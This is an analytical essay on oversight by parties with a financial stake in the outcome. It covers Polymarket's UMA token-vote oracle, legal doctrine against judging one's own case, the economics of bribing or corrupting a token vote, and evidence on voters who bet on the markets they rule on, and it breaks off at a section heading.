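# Oversight by parties who profit from the verdict: evidence from token votes, self-regulators and industry standards groups, and what it implies for AI

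## What counts as profiting from one's own verdict?

In many bodies that settle disputes, write rules or certify products, the people who decide also gain or lose money from the decision. In March 2026, for example, about $12 million of bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on public events, depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Polymarket leaves such disputes to an outside vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. Two of those voters held bets on "No," according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), in Barron's. Both voted "No," and the market resolved "No."

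A stake is a financial interest in which way a ruling goes. An interested party is a person or firm with a stake in a ruling it gives, votes on or pays for. Neither term implies anything about behavior, so the two voters were interested parties even if each voted exactly as he would have without a stake. Friendship, politics and pride can also bias a judgment, but the definition excludes them because they are harder to observe than a bet or a fee.

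UMA's vote is one kind of oracle, a procedure that feeds real-world outcomes into a blockchain contract (a program that holds money and pays it out by rule). The vote is token-weighted, meaning each token counts as one vote, and the majority's choice settles the contract (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Older arrangements raise the same worry. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. It is a supervised SRO if a government agency can review, change or overturn its rules and penalties. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry standards groups write technical specifications, such as those for electrical wiring, through committees that include manufacturers, and a product that fails to qualify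 can lose its market. Oversight of AI has no settled form yet. Developers test their own models, hire outside evaluators and give government institutes access, and there are proposals for an industry-funded regulator of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

People often describe the danger in all of these as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. But capture is different from having a stake in the verdict, and either can occur without the other. A civil servant with no shares and no hope of an industry job may still come to share the industry's view, perhaps because only industry people ever contact them. A self-regulatory organization includes interested parties from the start, yet it may still discipline its members severely. A stake is usually a matter of record, whereas establishing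 capture requires evidence about whom a body's decisions serve.

### Kinds of stake

The simplest stake is a bet or shareholding whose value depends on the verdict. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor of England, heard a canal company's suit against a landowner while he held shares in the company. The House of Lords ruled in 1852 that he should not have heard it, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. A stake can also be less direct. Peterson (2016) hypothesized in *Outer Limits of Bureaucratic Neutrality* that members of the US National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, favor firms from sectors in which they own stock.

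Payment by the judged party creates a different kind of stake. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the firm being rated or audited pays the rater or auditor. This year's fee may be the same whatever the finding, but the client can take its business elsewhere next year, which gives the rater or auditor a reason to be lenient. When the judged party can't choose its judge, payment can instead encourage harshness, as it did for the Ohio mayor described below, whose fees were paid by people he convicted.

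Members of the judged industry have a smaller stake, which they share with everyone else in the trade. A broker on a panel that judges another broker may gain nothing from that one case. But he gains if the panel is lenient about conduct he also engages in, or if a severe ruling protects the trade's reputation, so it isn't obvious in advance which way he leans. A competitor's leaning is easier to predict, because he profits when the ruling bars the other firm, delays it or raises its costs.

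A manufacturer on a standards committee can easily be both a fellow member and a rival. He is a fellow member when the committee decides how strict a standard should be for everybody, and a rival when it decides whether to admit a new product that would undercut his own. The same committee could then be too lenient in the first decision and too strict in the second, and a study that tested only whether industry bodies are lenient overall might miss both biases because they cancel out.

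### The maxim against judging one's own case

The legal objection is known by the Latin phrase *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in his own case." A Roman imperial decree set out the rule in 376, and the English judge Edward Coke brought it into modern use in the seventeenth century. In Dr. Bonham's Case (1610), the College of Physicians in London had jailed a doctor for practicing without its license. Coke objected that the College was acting as judge when it stood to collect half of the fines.

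The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, ran a court that tried liquor offenses from all over Hamilton County, which had more than half a million people. The state and the village each took half of the fines. From its half, the village paid the prosecuting attorney 10% of each fine and the detectives 15%, as an ordinance required. The mayor judged the cases without a jury and received his costs only if he convicted. These came to $12 in Tumey's case and to $696.35, on top of his salary, over less than eight months of 1923. He had also told villagers that he would carry on "the Liquor Court" if the village needed the money, and otherwise not.

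Chief Justice Taft's opinion reversed the conviction on two grounds, the mayor's own fees and his responsibility for the village's finances. Taft allowed that some mayors would never let $12 in fees affect their judgment. But due process, he wrote, rules out any procedure that would offer "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to tilt the balance against the accused. Ohio argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine of $100. Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence. The Court therefore reversed the conviction without any showing that the money had changed a verdict.

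The rule has limits, which mostly depend on how large and how direct the judge's interest is. Taft discussed an old South Carolina decision about a Charleston judge who, as a city resident, shared the benefit of a $20 fine with thousands of others. The court there thought such an interest too slight to affect anyone's mind. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor whose salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), it applied *Tumey* to a mayor who took no personal share of the fines but whose village drew much of its income from them. Taft also noted that earlier courts had been more lenient when every available judge had the same interest. Ohio had other judges available, but a technical field in which most of the experts work for the firms being judged may not have enough disinterested ones. The legal scholar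 Adrian Vermeule has argued that the maxim should often give way to considerations of this kind.

*Tumey* concerned a fee, but the U.S. Supreme Court extended its principle to competition in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a case closer to the position of an industry body. The Alabama Optometric Association admitted only optometrists in independent practice. In 1965 it charged a group of licensed optometrists with unprofessional conduct because they worked for a corporation, Lee Optical, and asked the state's Board of Optometry to revoke their licenses. Every member of the Board belonged to the Association. Half of the optometrists in Alabama were corporate employees, so a ruling against the accused could have brought the Board's members a great many patients.

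No Board member would have received a fee for revoking a license. Members would have gained only if customers changed shops, which is much less certain than receiving $12 on conviction. A federal court still found the interest sufficient to disqualify the Board, and the justices agreed unanimously. However, they set aside the order against the Board and sent the case back for reconsideration, because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile held that state law allowed licensed optometrists to work for a corporation.

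*Gibson* left practitioner-run boards legal. According to the annotations in Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, courts presume that adjudicators are honest, and whoever objects must show the conflict. Six years later, in *Friedman et al. v. Rogers et al* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that reserved four of six seats on the state's optometry board for members of one professional association. An optometrist outside the association was entitled to a fair hearing if the board brought a disciplinary case against him, but he could not object in advance to who sat on it.

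### Four things a stake may change

A stake in the verdict may change how someone votes, the result, the voting rule, or the behavior of those who expect to be judged. Evidence of one of these effects is often poor evidence of the others.

A stake changes a vote when the voter would have voted differently without it, but it changes the result only if the margin is small enough. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the votes of people with bets "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all," and for the Trump-Xi market he may well be right. But this defense is incomplete, because voters influence one another. On March 29 the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5%, apparently because a voter with roughly a tenth of the voting power had announced support for "Yes" in the online forum where UMA voters argue. American courts don't always accept the defense either. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*,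 which Justia summarizes, a state supreme court judge took part in the case of a prisoner against whom he had earlier approved seeking the death penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back even though his vote wasn't decisive, because his participation had tainted the court's deliberations.

An interested party can also change the result by helping to choose who votes, even if every vote is honest. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.*, a company faced a $50 million jury verdict, and its chairman spent $3 million to help elect a justice to the court that would hear the appeal. The justice then joined a 3-to-2 majority that overturned the verdict. He may have voted as he would have for any other party, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found a serious risk of bias. Similarly, a firm that picks its own auditor doesn't need to corrupt anyone if it can choose one who already agrees with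 it.

Influence over the rule can matter more than influence over votes. Late in the Trump-Xi dispute, Polymarket announced that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" of a conversation, which made press agreement the test and set aside the president's own word. Dozens of UMA voters then switched. Nothing in Devor's account suggests that Polymarket had money on "No," but an interested party with the power to set the test would have had little need to vote. Industry bodies routinely have that power. *Wall v. American Optometric* describes nine optometrists who sued in 1972 to stop new rules that would force many in the trade to change how they practiced. They objected that the board members, as practicing optometrists, had an economic interest in the rules. Together with *Friedman*, the dispute shows a gap in the legal protection, since the right to an impartial tribunal is strongest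 when a board disciplines a named person and much weaker when the same board writes the rule that he is later accused of breaking.

A body's bias can change how people behave without showing up in its rulings, so a count of biased rulings would miss these effects. The charges against the Lee Optical employees were pending from October 1965, and the Board scheduled no hearings before May 1971. An optometrist who turned down a corporate job in those years for fear of losing his license would have given the independents what they wanted without a verdict. Expected leniency can also affect conduct, since a factory that expects a friendly inspection has less reason to clean up.

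### Did the stake cause the vote?

The hardest problem in interpreting this evidence is that people bet on what they believe, so a vote can match a bet without being influenced by it. Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled and found voters with live bets in 36 of them. In every case the vote matched the bet. But a trader who thinks Trump and Xi never spoke will buy "No," and if he later votes, he will vote "No" for the same reason.

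A voter who follows his money always votes the way he bet, but an honest voter nearly always does too, so a run of matches hardly favors either account. A perfect run might still look suspicious, since honest people sometimes change their minds. If one in twenty did so between bet and vote, and we count one independent voter per market, 36 markets would all match about 16% of the time (0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16). If one in ten did, the figure would be about 2%. Even this check is unreliable, because Polymarket trading continues during the vote, so a voter who changes his mind can sell his bet and drop out of the count.

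A voter may also decide how to vote before he bets. If he controls enough tokens to influence the result, he can then place a matching bet and profit from his verdict, even though the money never changed his opinion. Betting may also improve a voter's judgment by making him examine the facts more carefully. A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes he voted on, made that defense. He said people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, according to the newsletter ReadOn, in *Strange Judges*.

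Other kinds of stake raise the same difficulty. Alabama's independent optometrists may have sincerely believed that corporate employment was bad for patients. People who believe this tend to go into independent practice, and years of independent practice probably strengthen the belief, so asking the optometrists about their motives would not settle much.

It is easier to separate the effect of a stake from sincere belief when people acquire the stake for reasons unrelated to what they believe. The cleanest design assigns stakes by lot, so that judges with and without one are otherwise the same on average. Failing that, a researcher can follow the same people as their stake comes and goes, or compare interested and disinterested voters on the same question, though the interested voters may simply know more. Where the truth is measurable, a second, independent measurement, called a back-check,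 can test whether an auditor reported truthfully. One back-check shows only that an auditor was wrong, not why. If auditors err mostly in the direction that pays, and the errors shrink when somebody changes who pays them, sincere belief becomes a poor explanation.

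## How is a vote of token holders supposed to produce honest rulings?

Courts remove a judge who has a financial stake in the case. UMA lets people vote even if they have bet on the market, and tries to make dishonest voters lose money. Its stated aim in *The Economics of Truth* (2025) is to make honesty "the most profitable strategy."

The idea of settling bets by vote predates UMA. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, describe Truthcoin, a 2014 design in which voters would decide the outcome of each market and lose money for voting badly. UMA instead uses an "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a proposed answer without a vote unless somebody objects.

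### From a proposed answer to a token vote

Suppose a market asks whether a bill will pass by Friday. Each winning share will pay $1 and each losing share nothing. After the deadline, a proposer submits an answer, such as "Yes," and deposits a bond, typically $750. UMA now accepts proposals only from a whitelist of addresses with a record of accuracy, although Polymarket still tells its users that anyone can propose. Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, manages the list at its own discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. UMA reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after enforcement of the whitelist began in September 2025.

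Anyone may object by posting a bond equal to the proposer's during a challenge period that usually lasts two hours. A routine sports result may settle in 15 minutes. Risk Labs runs an automated check on proposals and can extend the period for those it flags. If nobody objects, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.

The first dispute only starts a second round with a new proposal. UMA's voters still rule on that dispute, but their answer does not settle the market. UMA says this keeps one careless proposer or disputer from holding up a market for days. If somebody disputes the second proposal too, the market waits for the token vote. A disputer who is right receives half of the proposer's bond, and one who is wrong loses his own.

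Before the vote, people post evidence and argue on UMA's Discord server for a day or two. Holders who have staked (deposited) their tokens then have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote and another 24 hours to reveal it. According to UMA, the secrecy stops lazy voters from copying each other and dishonest ones from coordinating. But only the ballots are secret, so a large holder can still announce his view during the debate, as one did in the Trump-Xi dispute.

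An answer wins if 65% of all staked tokens back it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question moves to the next round. Voters can also answer "too early," meaning the proposer acted before the market was ready to settle. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that 1,792 of 3,323 UMA votes recorded before June 2026, or 54%, ended in that verdict. Many disputes are therefore about timing, and the right answer in those disputes is often easy to see.

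Stakers earn new tokens at a rate of about 17% a year, however they vote. For each vote that a staker misses or casts against the majority, UMA takes 0.1% of his stake and shares it among the majority. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the designers chose 0.1% so that the penalties for missing every vote would cancel out a staker's rewards. At today's rates, about 170 missed or losing votes a year would do so. Polymarket alone had more than 1,150 disputed markets in roughly the first five months of 2026, so a staker who never votes probably now loses tokens on balance.

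UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. This figure measures how rarely anyone objects. It is good evidence that the system is cheap to run, but it doesn't show whether the votes are honest.

The process also requires more trust in people than the word "decentralized" suggests. In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed the contract that links UMA to Polymarket's newest version. According to its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), UMA's team opens each request and sets its bond and challenge period, and a market records an outcome only after a trusted "resolver" settles it. The auditors assumed that all these operators act honestly.

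### Why voters might converge on the truth

UMA has no list of correct answers to check votes against, so it treats the majority's answer as correct. Each voter therefore has to predict how the others will vote. In theory, they will settle on a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is a choice people make without communicating because each expects the others to make it. For example, two tourists who lose each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. In a vote on whether a bill passed, voters are supposed to settle on the answer in the public record.

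The penalties explain both the appeal of the theory and the main objection to it. Let *s* be a voter's stake and *q* the probability, in his estimation, that the majority will answer "Yes." Leaving aside the small bonus for being in the majority, his expected loss is

- 0.001 × *s* × (1 − *q*) if he votes "Yes," and
- 0.001 × *s* × *q* if he votes "No."

"Yes" is therefore the cheaper vote whenever *q* is above one half. The voter's own opinion about the bill matters to this calculation only insofar as it helps him guess what others think. His best policy is to vote with the majority everyone expects, whether that majority is truthful or false, and the payments are the same in both cases. UMA's *FAQs* acknowledge that "voters are incentivized to vote with the majority."

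The truth has an advantage because it's usually easier to guess than any particular falsehood. That advantage is large when the evidence is public and the rules are clear, but it shrinks when a market's wording allows two readings. Voters then need some other way to predict one another, such as a clarification from Polymarket or the announced view of a large holder.

In UMA's defense, paying voters for accuracy would require an authority that already knew the answer, and UMA is designed to work without one. The pressure to conform in any single vote is also slight. Someone with 100,000 tokens, worth about $51,000 in May 2026, would lose about $51 by voting with the minority. An honest dissenter can easily afford that, but so can a voter with a large bet on the outcome, which is why UMA doesn't rely on slashing to stop deliberate corruption.

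### What it costs to corrupt a vote

UMA's second claim is that corrupting the vote costs more than it yields. UMA wrote this in its older documentation as an inequality:

**CoC > PfC**

The profit from corruption (PfC) is the most an attacker could make by dictating the oracle's answers, added up over every contract that relies on them. The cost of corruption (CoC) is the price of enough tokens to control the vote, which at that time meant 51% of the tokens taking part. UMA planned to keep CoC above PfC by charging the contracts fees and using the money to buy and destroy tokens, which would raise the price of the rest. Token holders had to monitor both amounts by hand, and they could miss part of the profit because a contract can use UMA's answers without registering.

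The threshold is now 65%, but UMA's *FAQs* describe it as 65% of all tokens in one passage and 65% of staked tokens in another. At the May 2026 price of about $0.51 per token, 65% of all tokens was worth about $30 million, based on the 90.6 million in circulation that Invezz listed in early June. But only 19.2 million tokens voted in one late-May round, according to Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, a third-party tracker. If those were all the staked tokens, 65% of them came to 12.5 million, worth $6.4 million.

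An outsider would need more than that, because the tokens he bought and staked would add to the total. To reach 65% against 19.2 million tokens staked by honest voters, he would have to stake about 35.7 million, which would cost $18 million even if his buying didn't raise the price.

The possible profit from a false ruling depends on open interest, which is the money still staked on the outcome. Trading volume is a poor substitute because it counts the same share again each time someone resells it. The $85 million in the title of The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) appears to be volume, so the possible profit in that dispute was probably much smaller.

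In a disputed market with $5 million of open interest, the largest size in Liu and colleagues' hypothetical cases, shares in the losing outcome trade for almost nothing once the true outcome is plain. An attacker who bought them all and then secured a false ruling could redeem them for $5 million. The attack looks like a bad deal at a cost of $18 million for an outsider, or even $6.4 million for the tokens already in the vote.

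But the purchase price is the wrong cost to compare. An attacker who buys tokens still has them after the vote, and someone who already owns them doesn't have to buy any. All that an existing holder puts at risk is the slashing penalty and any fall in the token's price. Let *V* be the value of the attackers' tokens and *d* the fraction of it that a corrupt ruling would wipe out. If the attack succeeds, the condition for safety is

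***d* × *V* > PfC**

With *V* at $6.4 million and a possible gain of $5 million, *d* has to be at least 79%. If the price fell by only 20%, the attackers would lose $1.3 million on their tokens and come out $3.7 million ahead.

The condition leaves out slashing because only voters on the losing side are slashed. If the attackers lost the vote, they would pay 0.1% of their 12.5 million tokens, or about $6,400. If they won, UMA would count them as the accurate voters and pay them the penalties taken from the honest minority.

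UMA agrees that the token's price is the real safeguard. Its *FAQs* predict that after a corrupted vote the token's value "would likely collapse." Voters couldn't escape the collapse by selling at once, because they have to wait a week to withdraw staked tokens. A collapse is plausible after a flagrant lie, such as a ruling that the loser of an election had won. It's less plausible after a self-serving choice between two defensible readings of a market's rules, which outsiders might not recognize as corruption.

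The safeguard also weakens whenever the token loses value for other reasons. At Invezz's early June price of $0.40, the same 12.5 million tokens were worth $5.0 million, so even losing their entire value would only have offset the gain in the example. The token then reached a record low of €0.28 on August 12, according to Revolut's *UMA price*. The threat of a single fall in price also has to deter attacks on every market open at the time.

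### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The calculation so far treats the attackers as a single owner who bears the whole fall in price. Real voters are separate people, and an outsider can exploit that. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, showed how in *The P + epsilon Attack* (Ethereum Foundation, 2015), eight years before UMA adopted its current voting system.

Suppose that each voter who matches the majority earns a reward *P* and everyone else earns nothing. The true answer is "No." A briber promises to pay *P* plus a little more (ε) to anyone who votes "Yes," but only if "No" wins. A voter's payoffs are then:

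| | Majority votes "No" | Majority votes "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| He votes "No" | *P* | 0 |
| He votes "Yes" | *P* + ε | *P* |

"Yes" pays more in both columns, so a voter who cares only about these payments will choose it however he expects the others to vote. If all the voters reason this way, "Yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. He only has to convince them that he would pay if he owed the money, which he can do by locking it in a blockchain contract.

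Under UMA's rules, the briber would have to lock up only a small sum. A truthful result requires 65% of the stake, so he could owe money to holders of at most the other 35%. Including the bonus for the majority, a voter on the losing side ends up worse off than one on the winning side by about 0.15% of their stake. With 19.2 million tokens staked at $0.51 each, the most he could owe is about $5,300, plus the small premium.

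The prospect of a fall in the token's price does little to stop holders from taking Buterin's bribe. If "Yes" wins, the price falls for every holder, including those who refused the bribe, and a small holder's vote almost never decides the result. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes the same argument about the miners who run some blockchains. Each small miner hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so spreading power among many miners can make them cheaper to bribe. Large token holders are harder to bribe this way because their votes may be decisive and they would bear much of the loss. UMA's concentrated voting power therefore gives some protection against the bribe, even though it makes collusion easier.

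A voter's own bet on the result has nearly the opposite effect. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes that reward obedience from bribes that pay only if the attack succeeds. A bet resembles the second kind, but it pays the voter whether or not he voted for the winning side, so it gives him a reason to vote dishonestly only if his vote might change the result or influence other voters. Bets should therefore tempt large holders most.

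UMA's *Known Issues*, written for an earlier version of the system, analyzes a simpler bribe. The briber pays *x* for each corrupt vote whatever the result, and honest voters share newly created tokens if they win. If each vote earns *r* when everyone is honest, each honest vote earns *r*/*p* when only a fraction *p* of voters are. The briber has to corrupt half of the voters, so *p* is one half and any bribe above 2*r* is enough. UMA called this "problematic" and suggested that token holders could vote to raise *r* whenever a bribe appeared. They would want to, since a successful attack would ruin the value of their tokens. But they would have to learn of the bribe and then pass the change, using the same two-day voting process, before the corrupted vote closed.

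Buterin's argument is limited because it assumes that voters trust the contract, understand the offer and care only about the payments. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even a simple Schelling vote may be somewhat resistant to such bribes. Still, if a system's security depends on financial incentives, it is hard to rely on voters' consciences when those incentives favor dishonest votes.

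### Larger penalties and an outside reviewer

Liu and colleagues propose to replace the hoped-for fall in the token's price with a penalty that matches the temptation. When somebody challenges a proposed answer, their protocol estimates the most that a false ruling could yield, using the market's open interest. It then divides that amount by the share of the vote needed to win:

**required stake = possible gain ÷ 0.65**

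A market with $5 million of open interest needs $7.7 million of stake. Anyone who controls 65% of that stake has $5 million at risk, and would lose all of it, rather than 0.1%, for a false ruling. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. Because they can commit the same tokens to several markets, the protocol also limits each voter's total exposure. A voter with $1 million could alone secure one market that requires $600,000, but not two.

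Such a penalty is only possible if someone other than the majority can declare the majority wrong, so the protocol adds a second tier of review. The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a period (48 hours in Liu and colleagues' simulation). During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the vote was false, the payouts still stand, but the protocol takes the stake behind the vote and uses it to compensate the traders who lost out. The reviewer decides a market's outcome directly only when the market is too large for the available stake to secure.

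Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026, using UMA's actual stakes and token prices. In 24 of them, the required stake was larger than all the stake available, which means the possible gain was greater than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. These are less than 1% of the sample, but an attacker can choose which markets to target and would choose these.

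For the rest, the simulation estimated how much the protocol would have to pay voters to check the evidence. In 99% of markets, the reward needed was at most about $20 if checking cost an average of $0.20 (a voter helped by AI), $120 if it cost $1 (about five minutes of human work) and $480 if it cost $4 (about twenty minutes). All three amounts are below a single $750 bond.

The rewards are low partly because one or a few large stakers can often supply all the stake that a market needs. This keeps the protocol cheap, but it also means that one or two people may decide a "vote", which can then rely little on many independent voters converging on the truth. The estimates probably also understate the cost, because the model assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. A voter who thought the reviewer might make them would want extra pay for the risk of losing his whole stake.

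The paper proves that no group of voters can profit from a false ruling in any market that meets the protocol's requirements. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result before the stake is released, and that the reviewer always slashes the right voters. It therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who has a bet on the market, takes a bribe or depends on the platform for fees. Liu and colleagues show how a trustworthy reviewer could discipline voters who have an interest in the ruling, but they don't say who that reviewer would be or how to keep that person impartial.

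The proof also requires each market to have one correct answer that voters can discover with some effort. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets, such as those behind two of Polymarket's best-known disputes: whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit, and whether a company's Bitcoin sale counted if it took place before the deadline but became public afterward. A reviewer could pick one reading of the rules in such a case, but would find it much harder to justify confiscating millions of dollars from people who had voted for the other.

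## Have token voters with bets on the outcome changed the rulings?

In May 2026, two American newspapers used public blockchain records to count how often UMA's voters rule on markets they have bet on. Both found many such voters, but the figures don't show that a bet ever changed a ruling. The clearest case of a false ruling, over a Ukrainian mineral deal, involved one very large token holder. In two later disputes, the vote followed a reading of the rules that Polymarket had announced, and either result is hard to prove wrong.

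### How many voters have bets?

Devor's random sample for Barron's consisted of 50 markets from a recent four-month period, and he used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records. At least one voter had a live bet in 36 of the markets (72%). Every voter with a live bet voted the way they had bet, which honest voters would usually do too.

The Wall Street Journal's analysis appeared a few days later, in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). It opens with a $567 bet that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a cease-fire. Traders argued over whether Israel's subsequent truce with the Lebanese government counted. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). In roughly one dispute in five, at least one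 voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Market Briefs, a financial newsletter, reports more than 300 such disputes in a year, out of nearly 2,000 disputed contracts.

If most active voters have Polymarket accounts but only a fifth of disputes include a voter with money on the outcome, then voters who trade on Polymarket must usually have no bet on the disputes they judge. This counts in UMA's favor, but the Journal probably missed some bets, because voters can place them from wallets that nobody has linked to them.

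The two newspapers' figures, 72% and roughly 20%, are too far apart for chance to explain. If 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets have interested voters, the true share is probably between 58% and 83% (95% confidence interval). A recent surge in betting by voters can't explain the gap either. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket markets in March 2026, and Market Briefs reports 230 disputed contracts in April. If 72% of these had interested voters, those two months alone would have produced about 420 such disputes, roughly as many as the Journal found in a whole year.

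The most likely reason the figures differ is that the newspapers used different tests for linking a voter to a bet. When somebody bets from one wallet and votes from another, a researcher has to infer that the same person owns both. Chepkova writes that the Journal found voters "directly linked" to Polymarket accounts, which may mean it required strong evidence. Barron's may have accepted weaker links or counted smaller bets, but Devor doesn't describe his test in enough detail to tell. One in five is the safer minimum, though the true share could be much higher.

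Neither count would include bettors who lobby voters but never vote themselves, which they can do without owning any UMA tokens. DL News reported on two people who said they had not swayed the debate by posting from several accounts on Discord and Polymarket. They claimed instead that other groups were working together to get the rulings they wanted.

### How much power do the largest voters have?

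UMA counts votes by token, not by person, so the effect of interested voters depends on how much of the vote they control. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. Bloomberg found similar concentration over a longer period. According to a summary of Bloomberg's analysis by Coinlive, a crypto news site, more than 6,400 addresses voted on Polymarket disputes over three years, and nine of them had nearly half of the voting power.

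Voting power may have become more concentrated. In mid-2025, The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the ten largest voters' holdings at about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average turnout. But the Journal looked at who voted in each dispute, so part of the difference between the two figures could come from their methods.

An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens, so ten wallets with just over half of the votes can't pass a ruling alone, but they can block one, which takes only a little more than 35%. A blocked question goes to another round, which gives the large holders time to persuade the rest. Smaller voters also have a reason to join them, because UMA penalizes those who end up in the minority.

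The nine wallets in Bloomberg's analysis voted with the winning side in almost all disputes. This could have happened because they decided the results, because they were good at judging evidence, or because most of the questions were easy. The wallets are anonymous, as Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether they belong to nine people or fewer, or how much those people have bet.

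### Two defenses of the system

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes of people with bets "were meaningless to the final resolution." As a claim about vote totals, this may well be true of most disputes. Suppose "No" wins with 75% of the staked tokens, and voters who had bet on "No" hold 5%. If they had all voted "Yes" instead, "No" would still have had 70%. If "No" had won with only 68%, the same switch would have left it with 63%, too little to settle the question, which would have gone to another round. A small group of voters with bets can therefore delay a ruling, but would rarely be able to reverse one.

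Lambur's defense is weakest for disputes in which a large holder has a bet. When ten wallets cast half of the votes, they average 5% each, and one voter in the Trump-Xi dispute controlled about 10%. Votes and bets are both on public blockchains, so anyone who can link the wallets could remove the votes of people with bets from each dispute and check whether the winning answer still reached 65%. Devor reports no such calculation and quotes no figures from Lambur. Even that test would miss a large holder's influence on other people's votes, which was considerable in the Trump-Xi dispute.

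Polymarket, whose website describes UMA holders as "an impartial arbiter," first argued in its reply that slashing creates "strong financial disincentives" against voting for a false answer, whatever bets a voter holds. But a 0.1% penalty that falls only on the losing side is too small to support that claim.

Polymarket's other argument was that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. That is probably accurate: nearly 2,000 disputes would be 0.21% of about 950,000 markets. But it counts a market with a few hundred dollars in it the same as one with hundreds of millions, and disputes become more frequent as markets get larger, according to Coinlive's summary of Bloomberg's analysis. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* gives a combined trading volume of over $1 billion for the roughly 230 contracts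 that went to a vote in April, or more than $4 million each. (Coinlive has $10 billion, which is hard to believe when Market Briefs puts a whole year of disputes at about $5 billion.)

Some of Polymarket's biggest markets have ended in disputes. In June 2026 traders were arguing over a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). The two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The market on Zelensky's suit drew about $242 million. Both figures are trading volumes, which exaggerate the money at risk, but a person who bets on large political markets is still much more likely to depend on a UMA vote than the 0.21% figure suggests.

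A low dispute rate also does not measure how well voters rule on the disputes they decide. Voters influence even markets that never reach a vote, because a proposer who wants to keep his bond will submit the answer he expects them to uphold.

### How often are the rulings right?

The best evidence in the voters' favor is that many of their questions are simple. Of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues tallied, more than half ended in "too early" and 68 in "unknown." Only 1,463 gave traders a yes-or-no answer, with 823 ending in "Yes" and 640 in "No."

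A large holder who almost always votes with the winning side looks less powerful if more than half of the votes concerned a premature proposal. The newspapers' counts of interested voters would also be more informative if they separated timing disputes from the rest. The one-in-five figure understates the problem in harder cases if voters with bets appear mostly there, and it matters less if they appear mostly in routine cases.

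A "too early" question can still do harm, because someone holding cheap "Yes" shares in an open market would gain a lot if voters accepted a premature "Yes." In the Ukrainian mineral dispute, the right answer was "too early," but the voters didn't give it.

One way to check the rulings is to compare them with answers from a source with no bet on the outcome. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five AI language models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They told each model to apply Polymarket's rules and to search only for information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times per market and counted its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result most often, in 232 markets (90%). A search version of GPT-4o agreed least often, in 71%.

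Agreement of 90% makes it unlikely that interested voters were overturning plain facts on a large scale. But it is weaker evidence about token votes than it seems, because the sample includes any market with at least one dispute. Wen and colleagues describe a typical market as one that was proposed, disputed, proposed again and resolved. Under UMA's current procedure, such a market settles on the second proposal, which nobody contested, so the voters' answer never determined the payout. The models may also have found later reports of the result despite their instructions. The 27 markets in which DeepSeek's answer differed from the final result would be the most useful for studying bias. If they had more interested voters than the other markets, that would be a reason for suspicion, but Wen and colleagues don't make the comparison.

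### Three contested rulings

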